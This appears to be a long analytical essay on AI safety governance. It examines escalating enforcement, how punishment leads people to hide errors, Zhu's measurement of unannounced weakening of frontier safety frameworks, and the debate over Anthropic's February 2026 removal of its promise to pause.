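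Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed something similar for businesses in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They pictured a regulator's options as a pyramid. The regulator handles most cases at the wide base, through persuasion. If a company doesn't cooperate, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then a civil penalty, then criminal charges, and finally suspension or withdrawal of the company's licence. A regulator that starts with punishment wastes money on companies that would have complied anyway, and may turn them into opponents.

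Persuasion works in this scheme because companies know that harsher measures will follow if they don't comply, so the regulator has to be willing to use them. The euro's deficit rules also had escalating steps, but ministers never took the last one against a country for its deficit. The scheme also assumes that the first violation won't be catastrophic. A regulator can reasonably begin with a letter when a company is late with a report on a harmless model, but not when the company is about to release a model that could help someone start an epidemic. Mild responses are therefore safest when the stakes are low, which is also when advocates of punishing small violations most want strictness. The two approaches are compatible if the regulator sends a letter for every violation and adds a stronger measure when a company repeats one.

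### Punishment and hidden mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood a clearance to land and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's crew never heard about the incident.

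The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national system for reporting mistakes. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so since 1976 NASA has received the reports and removed the names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days will normally escape a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record that the pilot broke the rule. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

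Denmark's experience gives a rough idea of how many errors go unreported when people fear punishment. In 2001 it made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers and protected those who reported their own errors from punishment. The number of reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. Most of the increase presumably came from more reporting rather than more errors. Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of hospital nurses, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, found a similar pattern. Teams with better leaders had higher recorded rates of medication errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to talk about mistakes.

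An AI company that punishes every lapse is hard to judge by its list of known breaches. The list may be short because staff are careful or because they are afraid to report lapses. Outsiders can't see most internal tests, so the company depends on its staff to report skipped ones. Punishing an employee who admits to skipping a test would appear to uphold the rule but make later skipped tests harder to find.

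Protected reporting goes too far if it becomes an amnesty for employers. The American system spares a pilot who makes an honest mistake, but it doesn't let an airline leave a confusing procedure in place. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly can waive most of the penalty for a company that finds, promptly reports and corrects its own violation, but it may still collect whatever the company gained by breaking the rule. Repeat violations generally don't qualify.

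### From people to companies

Hawken and Kleiman think quick, mild sanctions suit persistent offenders because many of them are impulsive and give little thought to distant threats. An AI company has lawyers and financial planners, so it can weigh a large penalty that may arrive in three years better than a typical probationer can. Severity may therefore matter more for companies than research on street crime suggests.

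Workplace safety provides some direct evidence. California's inspectors choose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random, which let David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compare 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones. They reported in 2012 that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 percent, with no detectable loss of jobs. In the same year, Amelia Haviland and colleagues reported that injuries at Pennsylvania manufacturers fell by around a fifth a year in the two years after an inspection that led to a penalty. They found no such effect after inspections without a penalty, or at workplaces with more than 250 employees.

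The Pennsylvania results suggest that companies sometimes need penalties as well as inspections to improve safety. They don't prove this, because inspectors impose penalties where they find serious hazards, and those workplaces have the most room to improve. The results also may not apply to leading AI developers, which employ far more than 250 people, because the effect was absent at workplaces above that size.

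Inspections can prevent injuries partly because the small violation can directly cause the large harm. If an inspector makes a factory replace a missing guard on a saw, the saw becomes less likely to cut off someone's hand. Graffiti can lead to robbery only by changing people's beliefs about what others will tolerate. Skipping a safety test is like leaving off the guard, because the test might have revealed a danger. If a company runs its tests but publishes its report late, the violation is more like graffiti. Enforcing the testing rule should therefore improve safety more than enforcing the publication rule.

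A small fine can also backfire. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began fining parents a small amount for collecting their children late. Late collections at those six roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of a service. A rich company could treat a small fine for a safety violation the same way.

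Certain detection can't prevent large violations alone, because a company that knows it will be caught still expects to pay no more than the fine. The maximum fine under SB 53 is probably enough to make a company write a report on time but far too small to make it hold back a leading model.

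## How have AI companies changed their safety commitments?

Even under SB 53, a company that finds its safety framework too demanding can publish a revised version instead of breaking it. Outsiders who want to hold the company to its promises then have to work out which ones it changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found that, on a strict count, companies' own accounts of their revisions fail to identify about two-thirds of the changes that matter.

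### Counting what companies leave out

Zhu collected the public versions of twelve AI developers' frameworks. Seven developers had published more than one version: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the South Korean company Naver. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from these seven and traced 710 commitments through them, counting as a commitment any statement that the company will do something, whether worded as "must" or only "may".

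Zhu looked for each of the older version's commitments in the newer one to see whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Commitments that appeared only in the newer version counted as additions. Zhu considered a change material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly it bound the company, what the company would publish, or what a test result would lead to. Rewording a commitment without changing its force didn't count as a material change.

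Zhu's last step was to judge what a reader would learn from the company's changelog or announcement alone. In its April 2026 changelog, Meta stated that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so Zhu coded the weakening as announced. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve, but in its changelog it mentioned only "adjusting" the schedule. Zhu coded this as partially announced, because readers would know the schedule had changed but not in which direction. In 2025, OpenAI replaced a promise to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing with a clause that left outside testing to its own discretion. It did not mention this in any of the twelve items in its changelog, so the change counted as silent.

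Let $M$ be the number of material changes in a revision, $P$ the number that the company partially announced, and $S$ the number that were silent. Zhu defines two versions of the "silent revision rate":

$$\text{strict rate}=\frac{S+P}{M},\qquad \text{lenient rate}=\frac{S}{M}.$$

xAI published no account of its revisions, so its four pairs have no rate. The other eight contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partially announced. That gives a strict rate of 64 percent and a lenient rate of 30 percent.

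| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
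| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver, July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |

Anthropic's account of its February 2026 revision ran to about 14,000 words but left two-thirds of the changes unidentified on the strict count. A marked-up copy of the old text would have shown every edit. Anthropic has published such copies for five smaller revisions, but not for that one. Companies have also changed a text without giving it a new version number. In March 2025, Meta replaced the file containing version 1.1 of its framework. The original covered models that matched or surpassed the best existing ones, but the replacement covered only models that surpassed them.

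Of the 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs, 230 (75 percent) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. On the strict count, companies failed to identify 70 percent of these changes, compared with 52 percent of changes that strengthened a commitment.

However, the 75 percent figure leaves out 173 new commitments. With them included, weakenings make up slightly less than half of all material changes. How reassuring that is depends on what the new commitments contain. Zhu's method counts a new promise to write a report and a lost promise to stop as one change each, though the first doesn't make up for the second.

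### Structural secrecy or decoupling

One of the two explanations Zhu considers for the missing information is structural secrecy, which Vaughan found at NASA. The people who write a changelog describe the revision theme by theme, as they understood it, and may overlook changes to individual commitments. This fits the many partial announcements, but it doesn't explain why changes that weaken commitments are harder to find than changes that strengthen them.

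The other explanation is decoupling, an idea that the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan developed in the 1970s. An organisation decouples when it maintains a formal structure for outsiders to see but works differently in practice. A company doing this would advertise its new safeguards and keep quiet about those it had loosened. Zhu thinks decoupling fits the gap between weakenings and strengthenings better, but doesn't conclude that anyone meant to deceive, since the people who write a changelog may just be more enthusiastic about their new policies.

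The evidence for decoupling is weaker than the headline figures suggest. On the lenient count, 33 percent of weakenings and 30 percent of strengthenings were silent, a difference that could easily be chance. Companies therefore mention the subject of a weakened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one. They more often leave out that the commitment got weaker, as Microsoft did with the word "adjusting". The comparison also rests on only 54 strengthenings, two of them from OpenAI's revision.

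The study's main weakness is that Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first round of coding, repeated it three times and provided the second opinions, all using Zhu's codebook. Where they agreed with Zhu, this showed that different models could apply the codebook consistently, but a regulator might still read the same texts differently. A smaller concern is that Anthropic's models were helping to code their own developer's revisions, which account for 165 of the 392 changes.

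Agreement was weakest on whether a company had announced a change. Two Claude models that had not done the original coding scored about 0.6 against Zhu's codes, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. When Zhu rechecked the disputed codes, the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 percent, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent. The strict rate is therefore more reliable, but it also depends on how changes are counted. It is 49 percent if each section of a framework counts once, however many commitments changed in it. Nobody has measured other industries the same way, so it is hard to say whether AI companies are unusually bad at announcing changes.

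### Other assessments

A study that used a different method also found weakening. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and the revisions lowered both companies' scores.

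xAI had committed in February 2025 to having outsiders test its safeguards, and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in some situations. By August it had dropped the commitment to outside tests and wrote only that it "may notify" law enforcement. Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function". It also changed the threshold for a model that speeds up AI research. The old text gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of what would count, and the new one referred only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

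Neither company clearly justified these changes. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that some of the changes may reflect learning, and that a company's internal practice can improve while its public document becomes vaguer. But they object that outsiders can't tell whether either has happened.

It is just as hard to tell whether companies keep the promises they leave unchanged. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* turned the eight promises that companies made to the US government from 2023 onwards into 30 yes-or-no questions. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. The scores measure public evidence, so a company that did the work but published nothing got no credit, although most of the promises didn't require publication. The promises were also worded so vaguely that the two scorers initially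 disagreed on about a quarter of their judgements.

The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, had an average score of 69 percent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than a year to comply, so the researchers suspect that the first group's existing practices already matched the promises more closely. If so, a high score may be weak evidence that the promises changed anyone's behaviour. The study also uses evidence only up to December 2024 and does not track change over time.

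The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tracks companies over time. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Of the eight companies also graded in the previous edition, four got a lower grade this time and one, Meta, got a higher one. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if a model approached a danger limit.

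That finding about pledges is more useful than the grades, which partly reflect two new indicators on harmful incidents and military use. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute also campaigns for stronger action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, accused companies of planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so" in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute. That accusation goes beyond the documents. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows weaker safeguards only if the company judges that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

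### Four small cases

In its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI promised a scorecard rating its models' risk in each category it tracked. When the company released GPT-4o in May 2024, it said only that the model didn't score above "medium" in any category. It later added a single overall rating to its website. It published the full results in August, about twelve weeks after the launch, and they were mostly reassuring, with a low rating in three categories and a borderline medium in persuasion. OpenAI didn't publicly explain the delay. The complaints came mainly from people who follow such promises closely, one of whom wrote that it would probably have been fine if OpenAI had admitted the delay and given a new date.

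On April 3, 2025, Google's head of product for Gemini said that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card because the company considered it an "experimental" release, according to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. By then, anyone had been able to use the model for free for more than a week. Google had promised the White House reports on "all new significant model public releases", a commitment Transformer quoted in criticizing the company. Calling the release experimental therefore reinterpreted that promise, much as OpenAI did when it claimed that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

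Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated April 16. Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", while Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the card's information on safety tests "meager". When the British lawmakers' protest came out in August, Google told Fortune (2025) that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model. Google also told Time that the institute had received the model only after the public release, so its tests couldn't have influenced the release decision.

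OpenAI openly announced the third change in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the full *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI can use this escape clause only if it rigorously confirms what the competitor has done, publicly acknowledges that it is adjusting its safeguards, judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keeps its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The company's stated reason is that a reckless competitor would raise the risk for everyone and limit how much good OpenAI's own safeguards could do.

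Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, found experts divided. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up", while others praised the company for publishing clearer risk categories. Critics concentrated on the clause that OpenAI had announced, but Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, spotted an unannounced change and objected to it. The company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (existing models trained further for some purpose). The new text put this in a footnote, and Zhu found no mention of it in the changelog.

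The last case concerns Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, which defines the attackers that the company must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights. These had included Anthropic's own employees, except any working for a foreign state. On May 14, 2025, version 2.2 of the RSP removed "sophisticated insiders" from the standard, meaning people who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic held that stopping such people went beyond the purpose of ASL-3. Eight days after the change, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, objected that the company had weakened the standard just before it had to meet it.

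Anthropic may have been right to narrow the standard, since an engineer who works with the weights every day is much harder to stop than an outside hacker. It had also published a marked-up copy of the revision. The timing is more troubling, because a company that narrows a standard a week before first applying it may be fitting the standard to the security it already has. NASA's limit for O-ring damage grew in the same way. The stakes were also higher than with GPT-4o's scorecard, because Anthropic applied ASL-3 when it could no longer rule out that its model was dangerous.

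### Did small lapses lead to larger ones?

xAI's honesty threshold comes closest to the slide that advocates of early strictness fear. The company exempted a coding model from it in August 2025, but the threshold was still in the framework that December, along with a plan to add more thresholds of the same kind. In June 2026, as Zhu records, xAI replaced it with a general statement that it would judge whether each risk was acceptable. So the company went from a numerical rule to an exemption, and then to no number at all. But MASK, the test behind the number, may also have been a poor measure of danger, in which case dropping it was reasonable. xAI published no explanation, so outsiders can't tell.

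OpenAI doesn't seem to make a habit of skipping safety reports, since it published its findings for at least five releases between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. However, it was late to publish the GPT-4o scorecard in 2024. The April 2025 revision replaced scorecards with differently named reports and dropped persuasion, the only category in which GPT-4o had reached medium. That week, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, while promising to publish its findings "with each frontier model release". By September 2026, the Midas Project was complaining about missing reports on the far more capable Astra models.

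Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy included a general commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. In October 2024 the company replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Zhu found no mention of this change in the policy's changelog. A narrower promise to pause training remained until February 2026, when Anthropic openly dropped it and explained its reasons at length. The company had less to give up by then because it had already removed the broader promise without publicly arguing for the change.

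By contrast, Google DeepMind strengthened ten commitments and weakened six in its April 2026 revision, a year after the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The criticism may have helped, though nobody has shown that it did. The company fully announced eight of the ten changes that strengthened commitments, but none of the six that weakened them.

These histories, like the famous constitutional cases, can't show how often a small lapse leads to a larger one. A fair test would start with small lapses, count how many weren't followed by a larger one, and separate the effect of a lapse from that of other pressures on the company.

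### Competition, learning and politics

Competition is the most obvious of those pressures, and companies mention it in their own rules. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision let the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with what competitors have released. Meta's threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible. Stelling and colleagues point out that if one company lowers its standards, the baseline falls for every company that measures itself against the others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, defends such terms, arguing that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage. But competition among the leading companies can't easily explain why Naver, which is not one of them, weakened eleven commitments while strengthening four.

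Companies may also have learned which of their rules were bad, as the rival view of early strictness would predict. A researcher unaffiliated with OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that it was reasonable to drop persuasion from OpenAI's framework, partly because it is hard to test for before a release. The 173 new commitments also fit this explanation, since companies that learn should add rules as well as remove them. The silence fits it less well, because a company that finds a flaw in a rule has good reason to say so, though the people writing the changelog may have overlooked the change.

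Politics also changed after the companies made their first promises to a White House that wanted to regulate AI. The next administration rescinded its predecessor's main AI order. The prospect of fines under SB 53 also gave companies a reason to remove precise promises before anyone could enforce them, so strict enforcement could lead to vaguer rules.

Some companies have responded by writing a separate document for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 covers models under the EU's AI Act. In it, OpenAI says that its Preparedness Framework will continue alongside the new document and sometimes go beyond the law. Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits from the RSP to a similar document and later withdrew that document's three earlier versions, so readers can't check its changelog against them. Zhu's figures show no sudden change when SB 53 took effect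 in January 2026. Weakenings made up 78 percent of the changes to existing commitments before that date and 72 percent after. But companies knew the law was coming and may have adjusted their texts in advance.

These explanations overlap, and there are too few companies to separate them statistically. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, had the same problem when comparing six ways of governing AI, including companies' voluntary commitments. Such commitments might fail because models are becoming too capable for people to oversee or because companies designed the commitments to be weak, and six cases were too few to tell which.

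Internal records would be the best evidence of why a company changed a safety rule. If its tests had shown that the rule was flawed before anyone proposed changing it, that would suggest the company changed it because of what it had learned. If the proposal followed a competitor's launch or a failed test on a product that was nearly ready, competition would be the more likely reason. Minutes could also show whether managers used earlier exceptions to justify later ones. Vaughan could study this at NASA because the agency had kept its waivers and launch reviews, but AI companies publish very few such records.

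Outsiders could still make progress with the texts Zhu has released by estimating how much each commitment would cost to keep, noting how precise it was, and comparing the date of each change with the dates of product launches and new laws. If competition drives the revisions, companies would probably weaken expensive commitments first, often shortly before a launch. If companies are worried about being sued, they would probably remove precise commitments first, even those that cost little to keep.

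## Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause, and was that a breach?

AI companies rarely explain publicly how they came to change a safety rule. Anthropic's February 2026 revision is the main exception. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it at length on the day it came out, and some of his colleagues then argued about it openly with people who felt misled. Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so he isn't neutral, but few people know more about how the old policy worked in practice.

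### How the promise changed

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind its models. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on the British government's proposals, the company called the commitment to pause perhaps "the most notable aspect" of the policy and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

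Anthropic wrote in a footnote that even if other developers' models posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for its own models to do so. It expected most changes to the policy to be incremental, and foresaw loosening it substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it said it would consult governments and make its case in public as far as possible.

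The second version, of October 2024, had a much wider escape clause, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the risk from its own systems, and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic put the clause in a footnote to section 7.1.7, which covers how it approves changes to the policy. Its changelog entry for October 2024 describes eleven changes and does not mention the wider clause.

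In that version, Anthropic's only promise about pausing was to stop training models that needed ASL-3 security until the security was ready, and it dropped that promise too in version 3.0. It now lists the safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs, and a less demanding set that it will follow whatever its competitors do. It promises to delay a model in only two situations, and only if the model is "highly capable", which roughly means it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

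| Situation | 2023 | 2024–2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Use interim protections or withdraw the model, and pause training of equally capable ones | No general promise to delay |
| A careless competitor is about to cross a threshold | No excuse, except in an "extreme emergency" | May lower its own safeguards | No promise to delay |
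| Anthropic has a clear lead | No special rule | No special rule | Delay until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or loses its lead |
| All close competitors have strong safeguards | No special rule | No special rule | Delay until its own are at least as good |

Anthropic no longer promises to hold back in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is the situation it says it wants to prepare for. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it might weaken if competitors had none, but now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs too or if it has a clear lead. They add that the company kept all its existing protections but weakened its promises about future ones, above all security against government hackers.

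Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with two kinds of document. The first is a Risk Report, which it will publish every three to six months. Each report will cover its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks, and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the danger. If the company goes ahead largely because competitors would create similar risks anyway, its board and its trustees must both approve the report. The second is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals on which the company will grade itself. Anthropic says these goals are "not hard commitments".

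### Karnofsky's argument

In the policy, Anthropic gives competition as its reason. It argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Karnofsky agreed but put more weight on flaws in the old policy's design. The difference matters because the old escape clause already let Anthropic respond to careless competitors. If competition had been the only problem, the company could have waited and used the clause.

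Karnofsky's argument starts with the old policy's requirement that any model able to dramatically speed up AI research have at least ASL-4 security, which meant protecting its weights from government-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of building such a model within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have that security by then unless the company stopped developing models, possibly for years, or put so much into security that it slowed down about as much. Declaring that a model had crossed the capability threshold would have done the company enormous damage, and the people who had to decide worked there. Karnofsky didn't think they had made any unreasonable decisions, but he had felt strong pressure to conclude that models fell short of the threshold, or that safeguards would be ready in time.

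Some of these decisions were close enough that pressure could have affected them. Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully replace an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling out this capability required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Crossing that threshold would not have forced a pause, but crossing the next one might have, and it depended on an even vaguer phrase, "dramatic acceleration".

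Karnofsky also thought that people had been too optimistic in expecting a model to become visibly dangerous early enough for a pause to persuade governments to act. Anthropic was instead in what he called a "grey zone", where it could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high. Nine months after it activated its ASL-3 protections, and despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence of a high risk that its model would help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons. He argued that if Anthropic had stopped development on evidence like that, the public would have considered it a false alarm and some competitors would have seen an opportunity.

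However, Anthropic had designed the old policy for this kind of uncertainty. If the company could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. That rule is sensible when it requires a better filter on questions about viruses, but Karnofsky's objection is much stronger when the rule requires stopping work for years.

Impossible targets can also waste effort. Karnofsky warned that staff who find a rule unreasonable tend to satisfy its wording and forget its purpose. The push for ASL-3 security led Anthropic to concentrate on a few measures against the theft of model weights, such as limits on how fast data can leave its network. He worried that the company had neglected duller work that would have helped against many more kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about whether ASL-3 was supposed to stop their own colleagues from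 stealing a model.

Karnofsky still believed in public targets, but thought the best ones are ambitious and achievable. He compared the new goals to those of a runner, who will finish faster when trying for a personal best than for a world record. His example of a useful target was Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving answers it should refuse. Building it took help from busy teams across the company, and he doubted Anthropic would have managed it without something like the policy. However, Anthropic built the defence under the old policy, when failure could have forced it to withdraw a model. Karnofsky thought most of the pressure came from having declared the goal publicly, but we can't tell from one success whether that would have been enough without the threat of withdrawal.

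No pause was due in February 2026, so Anthropic could have waited to drop the promise. Karnofsky argued that the old rules were distorting the company's work every day, and that if Anthropic dropped them at the last possible moment, competitors would conclude that safety promises last only until they become inconvenient. He had considered keeping the old policy and publishing the new one as a plan for when the escape clause applied, but thought that staff could not work towards two incompatible plans at once.

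He has a good point about timing. Anthropic had narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before first applying it, which looked much worse. But the February revision also removed the threshold for models that could replace an entry-level researcher, two weeks after Anthropic had said it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had crossed it. Under the old policy, Anthropic would then have had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own.

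### What has happened since

Karnofsky expected Anthropic to find it easier to be honest once an honest answer no longer forced it to stop. In November 2026, the company told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A company that had to halt training as soon as it said this would probably have waited for more evidence, so the announcement supports Karnofsky's prediction. But the announcement was in a filing for a share sale, and the legal risk of misleading investors gave Anthropic another reason to be candid.

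Outside reviewers found the company's earlier judgement less convincing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. If they had, Anthropic was slow to recognise it even though no automatic pause depended on it. Karnofsky's point about pressure also supports letting someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic has moved only part of the way towards this. Since April 2026 its trustees have been able to request an outside review and approve the choice of reviewer, but the reviewer can only comment.

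The Roadmap has a good record so far. By April, Anthropic had met two of its goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* adds that in October the company completed a system for finding jailbreaks automatically, almost three months early. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would meet that goal. But launching a project is much easier than finishing it, and nobody outside the company knows what it would have done without the Roadmap.

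### What the critics objected to

Few critics thought that Anthropic should pause simply because it had once said it would. Oliver Habryka, who runs a web forum popular with AI safety researchers, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he objected to what its staff had told people about it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Habryka as saying that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, an allusion to Homer's Odysseus, who has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can't steer towards the Sirens. Some employees had said that they were ready to pause if they could not keep out state-backed hackers.

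These are one person's memories of private conversations, but other evidence supports them. Soon after the first policy came out, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger has since said he meant only that the text stated the conditions clearly, not that they would never change. Another employee, Drake Thomas, conceded that the first policy and many of his colleagues' statements had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they turned out to be. He wrote that this "reflected pretty poor judgement and merits criticism", and included himself in that criticism. Habryka agreed that Karnofsky had always described the policy to him more cautiously.

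Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, asked when Anthropic had decided that its commitments depended on a favourable environment. The point of a commitment, he wrote, is that people can rely on it in bad times, "not just when they're easy to make". He also argued that Anthropic had used the policy to recruit people worried about safety, to dismiss critics, and to make the case for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. Thomas accepted that the policy had helped somewhat with recruitment, but said that Anthropic had meant it to make regulation more likely. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, this was time inconsistency as Kydland and Prescott described it, because Anthropic benefited from the promise early and revised it before the promise required it to pause.

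Karnofsky regretted that people treated any loosening of a policy as dishonourable, and wanted them to judge each revision on its merits. Mowshowitz replied that this reaction was the enforcement mechanism: "if you break the commitments, people will get mad at you". I find it hard to see what else could have enforced the promise, since no court or regulator did.

If outsiders judged every revision only on its merits, a company would have no more reason to keep a promise than to stick to any other plan. But anger is a poor way to enforce promises when it falls mainly on companies that announce their changes. Anthropic seems to have drawn far more criticism in February 2026, when it explained its revision, than in October 2024, when it dropped the broader promise without mentioning this in the changelog.

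Chris Painter of METR liked the new emphasis on public reporting but worried about "frog-boiling", in which danger rises slowly without setting off an alarm. A fixed threshold gives everyone a point at which to ask whether the company should stop. Without one, each model may look only slightly riskier than the last. Each Risk Report must discuss how Anthropic's safeguards have changed since the previous report, and NASA's standard for the O-rings loosened through comparisons of that kind. Each report must also estimate the absolute level of risk, which should help as long as the company's idea of acceptable risk doesn't drift too.

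### A revision and a broken promise

Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026; it did not breach it or grant an exception. By its own assessment, it had the safeguards that its models required, so the policy did not require a pause. Anthropic was open about the central change, although Zhu found that its account left many of the smaller changes unidentified.

Some of the company's explanations reinterpreted the promise. Karnofsky wrote of moving away from "implied unilateral commitments", and Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, denied that Anthropic was making "any kind of U-turn". But in 2023 Anthropic had explicitly committed in writing to pause, and had called the policy unilateral. A reader could fairly call the promise conditional in the second version of the policy, but not in the first.

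Even if Anthropic was right to revise its policy, it may have broken a promise, because a company can rewrite its own rules but cannot release itself from a promise to somebody else. Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, so a careful reader would have given the promise less weight. People have a stronger complaint if Anthropic's staff assured them that the policy was binding. Karnofsky said that he had seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom, and nobody has counted how many people chose a job or supported the company because of such assurances. Still, Habryka's account and Thomas's admission are enough to conclude that Anthropic broke its word to some people, even though the revision was probably right.

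Anthropic could also have made the revision sooner. According to Thomas, staff could read early discussion of something like version 3 in January 2025, and Karnofsky began pushing for the change the following month. Yet on March 31, 2025, Anthropic published a version in which it called its required safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". For about a year, outsiders relied on a promise that people inside the company were already trying to remove. However, a company doesn't have to announce every internal proposal, and the board approved the new policy only shortly before it came out.

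### Would stricter conduct have saved the promise?

Advocates of early strictness could point to the small departures from its policy that Anthropic admitted in October 2024. It had finished evaluations three days late, replaced one set of tests without updating the policy, left basic techniques out of other tests, and used some tests that were not designed to establish the required safety margin. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, and in three cases it changed or clarified the rule. From outside, this resembles NASA's habit of moving the limit to fit the damage, although Anthropic had better reasons. The safety margin, for instance, depended on predictions that its researchers did not know how to make.

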